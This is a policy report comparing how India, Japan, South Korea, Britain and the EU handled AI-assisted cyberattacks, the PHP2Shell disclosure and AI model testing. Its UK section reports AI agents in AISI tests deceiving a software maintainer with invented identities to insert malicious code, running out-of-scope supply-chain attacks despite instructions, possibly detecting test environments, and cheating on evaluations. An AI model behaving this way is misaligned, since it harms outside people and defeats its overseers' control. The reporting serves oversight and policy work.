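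CERT-In also recommended waiting periods for new payees, according to Infobae's *India identificó al grupo “Crafty Falcon” y cuatro herramientas de IA* (2026). Waiting periods suit a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but nearly every borrower is a new payee for a lender and may need the money the same day. A lender could instead delay a payment only if someone changed the account number after approval, which most customers would not notice.

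Police can also act against the mule accounts that receive the stolen money, whatever tool or model the thieves used. All 20 people arrested in the Delhi cases were accused of creating or obtaining such accounts. India's banks and police have authority over these accounts even when the hackers are abroad, and thieves don't benefit from a faster attack if they can't withdraw the money.

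## Japan's cyber emergency and the PHP flaws of October 2026

Attackers in Japan mostly sought customer records, while thieves were robbing Indian lenders. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* lists 22.5 million records from the software company Sourcenext, 14.6 million from the travel site Skyticket and 6.1 million from the railway operator JR East. Criminals also sold images of 1.6 million driving licences from the Times Car rental service, some for as little as 20 yen each. Japan's financial regulator warned banks not to accept driving licences from people opening accounts, according to ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026).

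Attacks on suppliers also interrupted services. On 7 October IDC Frontier, SoftBank's cloud subsidiary, said ransomware had disabled services for 495 companies and local governments. The food distributor Nissui stopped shipments to 1,200 business partners, and the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police went down. An intrusion at another supplier, Arcadia, affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities that rely on its disaster alerts. On 16 October the internal affairs minister told local governments to arrange more than one way of sending these alerts.

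On 9 October Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity body, declared "a state of emergency in cyber space". Taira was speaking for his party, and his declaration gave no agency new powers, although NDTV Profit (2026) reported it as a declaration by Japan. The party called for a government task force to promote AI-assisted defence and help smaller companies detect attacks.

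### How many attacks, and how many used AI?

The Japanese IT company Macnica counted 119 attacks in 2026 up to 6 October, compared with 86 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. About 81 of the 119 came after the end of June, so the daily rate since then was about four times that of the first half of the year.

The Straits Times gives a much larger figure, over 600 corporate incidents by early October, which also exceeds the total for 2025. Neither article defines what it counts, so the two figures can't be compared. A count of attacks might include the IDC Frontier ransomware attack once, while a count of company reports could include it again for every client that had to announce a disruption. Both figures leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, but both show a sharp rise in attacks.

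The best evidence of AI use comes from JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for cyber incidents, which investigated the attackers' servers. ITPro reports that JPCERT/CC found the attackers had used AI tools to scan for known vulnerabilities and attack through APIs. They had also analysed Android apps for flaws such as server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker use a company's own server to reach internal systems. The security company GMO Cybersecurity separately alleged that attackers had used a Chinese AI tool against retailers, financial firms and online shops.

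This shows that AI helped with some of the attacks but, as NDTV Profit points out, not that it was responsible for all of them. None of these reports estimates AI's share.

### An old PHP bug becomes an exploit

Japan was still dealing with these breaches when two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, emerged in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70 per cent of websites whose server language is known use PHP, including every site built with WordPress.

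Both flaws are in how PHP manages memory. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, which can leave some internal data half prepared, and later treats that data as valid. In the second, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already released, and a later request may use it. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) explains that an attacker could use either flaw to corrupt the server's memory and run their own code. The attacker needs no password, and a site can be vulnerable even if its own code has no mistakes.

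According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of the language's development, noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, and the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled.

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began examining PHP at the foundation's request, as part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme. In that programme, security engineers check findings before they reach maintainers and help write the patches. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI's own researchers identified the same cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

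A person had already seen the underlying bug, so headlines that credit AI with finding the flaws are only partly right. AI mainly helped show that the bug was dangerous, and it needed expert direction to do so. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes the security consultant Daniel Card as saying that a human decided where to look. Even so, the researchers took less than two weeks to find an attack that PHP's developers had missed since 2024. Maintainers of many other projects have set aside old bugs as too hard to exploit, and may need to look at them again.

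The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### Twenty-three hours without a patch

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and agree on a date for making it public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The period of secrecy, called an embargo, gives the maintainers time to write a patch and the companies that distribute the software time to prepare their own versions for release at the same moment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI coordinated researchers, maintainers, security companies and government cyber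 agencies for two months.

Such agreements depend on trust. Participants often mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show who may see the information, but the labels aren't legally binding, as Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* acknowledges. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) also warns that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date.

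PHP planned to publish its patches on 22 October. The embargo failed two days earlier, when a consultant posted the flaws' official identifiers on the Hacker News forum. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. The timeline below combines the foundation's account, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

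| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers began to spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announced that it would release the patches a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif posted a video of the attack by mistake |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest of several demonstration exploits that Amazon found that day appeared |
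| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard published software that contained the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP released the patches |

For about 23 hours, attackers knew that PHP had a serious flaw, but most website owners had no patch. Chainguard's fixed software increased the risk for everyone except its own users, because attackers could work out the flaws from it. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several researchers and made the fix public rather than keeping it for customers. But most sites could not easily switch to Chainguard's software that morning.

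A firewall rule that protects against a secret flaw can reveal it, since an attacker can send different requests and see which ones are blocked. For this reason, Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises an unnamed provider for turning on such rules before disclosure. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare, a competitor of Fastly, switched on its protections about nine hours early, including for free customers. By then exploits were circulating and Cloudflare was seeing attacks, so the early rules were probably justified. They would have been much harder to defend a week earlier, when the details were still secret.

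Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. These figures count requests, and one automated program can send many. About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The attack had proved harder to carry out on a live server than in a demonstration.

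### Was it worth going offline?

PHP released the patches at 11 pm in Japan, and the shutdowns there began the next day. Mizuho's bank and securities companies, the airline ANA, JR East and the National Tax Agency suspended services. Some customers could not open investment accounts or get digital boarding passes, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's banks and airlines pull digital services offline*. The government said it had confirmed no attacks that exploited the flaws.

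Japan had particular trouble because many companies run old versions of PHP. In a survey of companies listed in Tokyo, 70 per cent of those that used PHP were running versions that its developers no longer supported. The country also had 110,000 fewer cybersecurity workers than it needed.

Other governments also took services offline. Finland's state IT provider, Valtori, shut down public web services and warned that restoring them could take days or weeks because of the testing required, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws*. Business Standard's *Governments, firms rush to patch PHP flaws as cyberattacks surge globally* (2026) reported that more than 30 British government services were still offline on 22 October. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

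Taking a tax form or a company brochure offline for a day was reasonable, even though there were few break-ins. Some sites may have escaped because they were offline, and on 21 October nobody knew how hard the attack would be.

Suspending service was a much worse choice for a warning system. On 23 October SoftBank suspended emergency alerts to its mobile customers while it dealt with a PHP vulnerability, so they would not receive its earthquake, tsunami or evacuation warnings. The Straits Times' *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet* reported the suspension, which came a week after the minister told local governments not to depend on one provider for disaster information.

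India could avoid such a choice by deciding in advance which services must stay up. The operator of each one could keep a second system that runs on different software, or at least a way to block everyone except known users. CERT-In should advise owners to disconnect their systems rather than order them all to, because each owner knows what else would stop working.

### What CERT-In did that week

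CERT-In published vulnerability note CIVN-2026-0510 on 21 October and rated the flaws critical. The agency recommended restricting access, using web application firewalls, monitoring logs and checking backups, according to The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Flaw*. The newspaper named no Indian victims and found no official figure for how many Indian sites were vulnerable.

Some other agencies moved faster or advised stronger action. The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark* reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, issued its advisory on 20 October and told organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking sites offline. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, gave similar advice before the patch in *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, and told organisations to find every system that ran PHP. America's NSA also recommended taking systems offline if their owners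 couldn't patch them promptly. Reports of CERT-In's note do not mention such advice or indicate whether the note came before the patches, which PHP released at 7:30 pm Indian time.

Because of that timing, an organisation following CERT-In's 12-hour target for exploited flaws on internet-facing systems would have had to act by 7:30 the next morning, so it needed staff ready to work overnight. Indian administrators also had to deal with a separate security problem that week, involving certificates from the company eMudhra, according to Business Today's *AI uncovers critical PHP security flaws*.

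An earlier warning would have helped most. It is unclear whether CERT-In was among the government agencies that OpenAI consulted, but CERT-In could ask to be included next time. It would have to show that it could keep such warnings secret, since this embargo failed after people passed on the news without its conditions.

A public notice is simpler and doesn't depend on who is on a private list. In May, the developers of Drupal, a popular website system, announced a day ahead that they would release urgent patches during a four-hour period, and asked administrators to keep that time free. PHP's developers gave similar notice on 18 November, according to The Hacker News (2026), a news site unrelated to the forum. CERT-In could send such notices directly to Indian hosting companies and ask them to keep engineers on duty.

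#### Finding the servers

An agency needs to know where the software runs to decide whom to warn. It can scan the internet, but that works poorly for PHP because many servers do not reveal their PHP version, and some companies add security fixes to an old version without changing its number. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that teams relying on external scans "got misleading answers in both directions".

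Better information has to come from the owners. Japan's 2025 cyber legislation requires critical infrastructure companies to tell the government the make and product name of important computer equipment they install. India could ask for the same from power companies, banks and telecom operators, and add the main software components, since an equipment list might not include PHP. The NCIIPC already works with these sectors and could keep the register. It would have to guard the register carefully, because an attacker could use it as a list of targets.

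For government websites, the IT ministry could start with the National Informatics Centre, which hosts many of them. The centre can inspect those servers from the inside, so it doesn't have to rely on scans. It could probably produce a useful first list in weeks.

#### Helping small operators patch

Small shops on shared hosting often can't patch PHP, because the hosting company controls the server. WordPress's automatic updates didn't help, because the flaws were in PHP, not WordPress. The quickest way to protect these shops is therefore to contact their hosting companies, which are far fewer.

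Old versions of PHP are harder to fix, and Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 per cent of installations were running versions past the end of their support. The Free Press Journal told Indian sites on version 8.1 or older that they had no official patch and must upgrade, but @IT reports that PHP also published source code with minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. An administrator has to turn that code into a working program and install it. Most small businesses can't do this, but a hosting company or government data centre could do it for them.

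Suppose a state government has ten engineers and 1,000 PHP sites, 730 of which run versions 7.4 to 8.1. Upgrading a site takes two working days because the engineers have to rewrite and test old code. Installing a minimal fix takes two hours per server.

| Approach | Total work | Time for ten engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade all 730 sites | 1,460 working days | 146 working days |
| Install the minimal fix, with each site on its own server | 1,460 hours | About 18 working days |
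| Install the minimal fix, with the sites on 40 shared servers | 80 hours | 1 working day |

The state would still have to upgrade later, because the next flaw may not come with such a fix. PHP announced another flaw on 23 October, which affected only unusual configurations, and scheduled the repair for its routine release on 19 November.

### South Korea gives orders

South Korea faced similar attacks between late September and early October, when intruders took about 100,000 customer records from at least 16 financial institutions, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank. CrowdStrike linked these attacks to ARTEX, one of the tools CERT-In later found in India.

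The Financial Services Commission held an emergency meeting and directed financial institutions to block suspicious internet addresses, install urgent patches and temporarily isolate compromised systems. The government raised its cybersecurity alert level for the private sector and activated emergency measures in response to the PHP flaws, according to The Standard's *Asian governments step up cyber defences after PHP flaw* (2026). India's Reserve Bank has similar authority over lenders and could prepare such an order in advance, ready to issue within an hour of a warning from CERT-In.

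Since 11 September, South Korea has also been able to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its total revenue for severe, repeated or negligent violations of data protection law. For a company with revenue of ₹50,000 crore, that limit would be ₹5,000 crore, 20 times India's future maximum of ₹250 crore for poor safeguards. A limit based on revenue would give India's largest companies a stronger reason to replace old software. India's Parliament would have to change the law, though, and the threat of a large fine did not quickly make Korean companies secure, as the attacks of September and October show.

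### What Active Cyber Defence allows

Japan has gone further than either country in allowing the state to act against attackers. Its parliament passed the Active Cyber Defence legislation in May 2025, to take effect in stages. The Straits Times says Tokyo "enacted" the laws on 1 October 2026, which is probably when the power to disable attackers' servers came into force.

The government may collect internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders or passes through Japan between two other countries, but not traffic that stays inside Japan. It can do this by agreement with a critical infrastructure company or, under stricter conditions and with an independent commission's approval, without the consent of the people communicating. Software must pick out technical data, such as internet addresses and commands sent to machines, and discard the rest, so officials should not be reading anyone's emails.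 The legislation gave the government until November 2027 to begin collecting traffic, so the system may not be running yet.

Police may enter an attacker's server and disable malicious programs if waiting could cause serious harm to people or property. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act as well if a highly organised foreign attack threatens important systems and the police need their help. The same commission must approve either action beforehand, or be told afterwards if there was no time to ask. If the server is abroad, the police or the forces must first consult the foreign minister.

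These powers did little to help Japan in October. The Straits Times reports that the law targets state-backed sabotage of 15 critical sectors and does not currently cover ordinary criminal breaches of commercial companies. Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University told the newspaper there might be discussions about lowering the threshold. A lower threshold would not have helped much with PHP2Shell, because the attempts came from many places. The attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October came through a commercial anonymisation network, so disabling the last server in the chain would not have stopped the person behind it.

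#### Should India copy it?

Section 69B of India's Information Technology Act already lets the central government authorise an agency to monitor and collect traffic data for cybersecurity, and unlike the Japanese law, it does not exclude domestic traffic. Under the 2009 rules, the head of the IT ministry approves the monitoring and a committee of senior civil servants reviews it. India therefore needs an independent commission like Japan's more than it needs Japan's collection power. India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state may restrict it only by law and in proportion to a legitimate aim. A commission with a judge and technical experts would make it easier to show that the monitoring meets that test.

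The Information Technology Act does not give CERT-In the power to enter foreign servers, and the agency may not have the staff to do so. Attackers often route their traffic through computers that belong to someone else, such as a small company that does not know it has been hacked. Disabling such a computer could interrupt an innocent business in another country and destroy logs that investigators need. The other government might regard CERT-In's entry as a violation of its sovereignty, and the international rules on this are unsettled. Attackers who keep copies of their tools on several servers, as in the Crafty Falcon campaign, could continue from another one.

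In most cases India would do better to ask the hosting company to suspend the server and preserve its data. If the company ignored the request during an attack that was shutting down a power grid or the payment system, India would have a much stronger case for acting against the server directly. Parliament could allow direct action only in such cases, with approval from an independent commission and consultation with the foreign ministry, and require the government to publish how often it used the power.

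## The United Kingdom's own testing of foreign models

Britain, like India and Japan, gets its most capable AI models from American companies. But it tests many of them itself, sometimes before release, so its ministers don't have to take a developer's word for what a model can do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a major advance in hacking ability, a claim that was also good publicity for the company. The British government's AI Security Institute could check the claim because it had early access to the model. It had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older models, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

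### An institute without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. Its technical team passed 30 researchers in May 2024, according to AISI, and has since grown to more than 100. The team also studies biological and chemical risks, fraud and persuasion, so hacking tests are only part of the cost.

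Country News reports that developers give the institute their models under voluntary agreements. The institute has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. No British law requires any of them to submit a model, so a developer could stop at any time. They probably continue because they get expert testing, and because refusing would give Parliament a reason to make testing compulsory.

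AISI has so far published unflattering findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though an institute that depends on developers' goodwill might hesitate to embarrass them. The developers also give it more access than a customer would get, letting it switch off the filters that block hacking requests. In late July 2026 it was running Mythos 5 on these terms, while India was still negotiating for access to the older Mythos Preview.

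### What the cyber tests measure

AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a single system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real intrusion requires many such steps in sequence, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps, from scouting to a full takeover. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

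| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a better-defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
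| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. Two equally capable models, each with a 45 per cent chance of success per attempt, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons. The result on Cooling Tower, which the April version never completed, makes a real improvement more likely.

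#### How fast the models improve

To measure the trend, AISI estimates how long a human expert would take on each of its shorter tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

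The revision makes a large difference to planning. Task length grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, compared with a little less than threefold if it doubles every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

These figures are approximate, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task to keep results comparable over time, but allows up to 100 million on the ranges. Attackers can use more than 2.5 million tokens too, so the results understate what the models can do.

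The institute wrote that it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend. When the British government warned businesses about Mythos, officials told them that capability was doubling roughly every four months, according to IoT Insider. That figure is close to the institute's, but the warning omitted the institute's uncertainty about the trend.

### Would the models get past real defenders?

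The Last Ones has no defenders, and agents are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI's experts then spent five months building the Zero Energy range, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, which cites The Guardian. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

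Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate areas for office work, administration and research, with protection software on the machines and encrypted or signed internal traffic. AISI planted no weakness for the agent to find. The agent starts without a login and has to recover a scrambled copy of the research area's administrator password. An intruder on a Windows network can often use such a copy in place of the password.

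AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed. They formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to a single run, which took about a third of the model's median time.

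The range was still easier than a well-run network in several ways:

- Nobody was watching it. A security team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of probing and disconnect the affected machines.
- AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked the security patches issued since September.
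- A router error let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outer machine.
- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than Zero Energy, because attackers can exploit forgotten servers and deceive employees. Most real networks depend on cloud services, which the range doesn't include. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But that is less reassuring for a company that nobody monitors at night, because an agent that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took the median time would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

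Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to fix the router error and test agents from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. AISI has not yet announced a range where agents would face human defenders, the test that matters most to a bank.

### When the institute's own agents got out of hand

Testing a dangerous model can cause the harm the test is meant to anticipate. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber range challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

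Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

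AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also never told them not to deceive people. Some task instructions were wrong, which led agents to believe they could not solve the range by the intended route. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

The activity began on 25 July but went unnoticed until 28 July because nobody was watching the tests as they ran. General network monitoring then raised an alert, and the security team stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

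The incident also led AISI to test whether models attack software outside the scope of their task. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put it through mock security tests in which another AI model simulated the whole environment, so its actions could not reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope.

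AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers tests with OpenAI's cyber filters off, so the rates don't describe the public version's behaviour. The model may also have detected that the environment was fake and behaved differently. That is a serious weakness of this method, but testing the model on the real internet would be worse.

### What British agencies did with the results

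The NCSC uses AISI's measurements of the models to write its advice. After Zero Energy, it told organisations to redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, remove unnecessary internet access, patch within hours and monitor continuously. Most of this resembles CERT-In's advice of April and May, but the NCSC can support its advice with a test it helped design, which a security chief may find more persuasive in a budget meeting than a developer's announcement.

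Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI on how fast AI is advancing, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

Building defences takes longer than testing models. The signals-intelligence agency GCHQ is planning a national cyber defence system that uses AI, but it may take five years to build, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The government has repeatedly delayed its plan for protecting the wider economy, and was aiming to publish it on 9 December. In January the government admitted that it could not meet its target of securing all government organisations against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

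#### The attack on benefits services

On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions detected an attempt to get into its systems. The department pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British government department. It took down its online services as a precaution. Regular payments continued, but many people couldn't make a claim or report a change online, and the department put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines.

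Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back online first. The state pension and child maintenance services followed about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. The DWP said there was no evidence that it had lost customer data, and promised not to cut the benefits of people who missed appointments because of the attack. On 3 December it had no estimate of the cost, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

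It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attack. Burnham first told MPs that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street used the first, weaker wording. The government has not said which agency made the assessment or whether an AI agent carried out the attack itself. A fast attack might also come from ordinary automated tools.

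The NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Britain therefore had unusually good information about the threat and still had to take a vital service offline. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department followed the NCSC's advice until the government explains how the attackers got in. Burnham has ordered a review of every department's defences.

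### India's AI Safety Institute

India has an institute with a similar name but a very different structure. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry, coordinates the work, while universities and other partners do the research. This uses existing expertise cheaply, but it doesn't provide a permanent team that can start testing a new model the week it is released.

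The Mission's original budget set aside ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. Britain's initial £100 million was more than fifty times as much. The Mission chose eight research projects in 2024 and five more in 2025, on subjects such as deepfake detection, bias and privacy. One of the later projects, Anvil, is a tool for finding security weaknesses in AI models. It could help banks that use chatbots, but it doesn't measure how well a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

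The institute does not appear to have an agreement with any developer for access to models before release. It also has no publicly known role in CERT-In's tests of Mythos, although both organisations are under the same ministry. CERT-In has the model and the test facility, while the institute has links to researchers who know how to design experiments. India could divide the work between them much as Britain does between AISI and the NCSC.

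### What a small testing team would cost

A cyber testing team needs people who can build a realistic network, break into it themselves and tell whether an agent has succeeded or cheated. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The team also needs someone on duty at night, because a run can last more than 40 hours and AISI's July tests went wrong when nobody was watching. The salaries and fees below are assumptions.

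| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 12 people at ₹0.75 crore | ₹9 crore |
| Monitoring staff | 5 people at ₹0.3 crore | ₹1.5 crore |
| Outside security firm | Helps build and review one range | ₹3 crore |
| Human comparison | 2,000 hours of expert time at ₹5,000 | ₹1 crore |
| Use of models | 10 models, 100 runs each at ₹40,000 | ₹4 crore |
| Total | | ₹18.5 crore |

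The cost per run is roughly the $429 that AISI reports for GPT-6 Astra, so newer models could be cheaper. Salaries would remain the largest cost. A government team would compete for staff with banks and AI companies, and might have to pay higher salaries than those in the table.

One year would cost almost as much as the Mission originally set aside for all its safety work. Five years would cost ₹92.5 crore, less than 1 per cent of the Mission's budget. India can save some time by using Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. AISI's ranges are harder to share because, if they became public, models might learn the solutions in training.

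### Could India rely on British results?

India could rely on British test results for many purposes. If GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened Windows network in Britain, it can break into a similar one in India, and CERT-In would gain little by spending five months building its own test range. British tests also cover the open-weight models that worry India. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it performed worse than the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

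But AISI chooses what to test and when to publish. It has no particular reason to build a range that resembles an Indian lender's payment system, or to find out how many flaws Sarvam's models miss. Indian officials also see only what AISI publishes, while British agencies can ask for the details. India could ask for an agreement like Australia's, under which the British and Australian institutes share research findings and work together on testing methods. The UK–India Technology Security Initiative of 2024, which covers AI, would be a suitable forum.

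Britain would be more interested if India had something to offer in return. In a 2025 exercise, several countries' institutes divided up the testing of AI agents. Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. India could test for payment fraud and phishing in Indian languages, which British staff are poorly placed to judge.

The Indian team could begin by testing open-weight and Indian models, which require no foreign permission, on one range built like a small lender's network. The range should include the security staff that Zero Energy lacked. CERT-In could have a real lender's night shift defend it without telling them when the attack will start, and measure how long they take to notice. The lender can't get that number from British results, and could use it to decide how many people it needs on duty.

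## The EU's AI Act and the rules India is drafting

British testers see a model before release only because its developer agrees to show it to them. The European Union has made some of this scrutiny compulsory. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A developer outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there for officials to deal with. The EU has no more authority over California than India does, but companies have to accept its rules if they want to sell to Europeans.

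### What the Act requires

Every GPAI developer must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, 100 times the amount above which the Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose.

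These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The risks include cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties therefore cover both models that help criminals and agents that escape from tests.

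A developer that openly publishes a model with systemic risk still has these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in the EU has the same safety duties as OpenAI.

The reporting duty has two gaps. First, under the Act, an incident is serious only if it causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems and read only its sales figures, the incident might not qualify. Second, the developer must report to officials, but the Act does not require it to tell the victim, who has to fix the vulnerability.

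A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to fix problems. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

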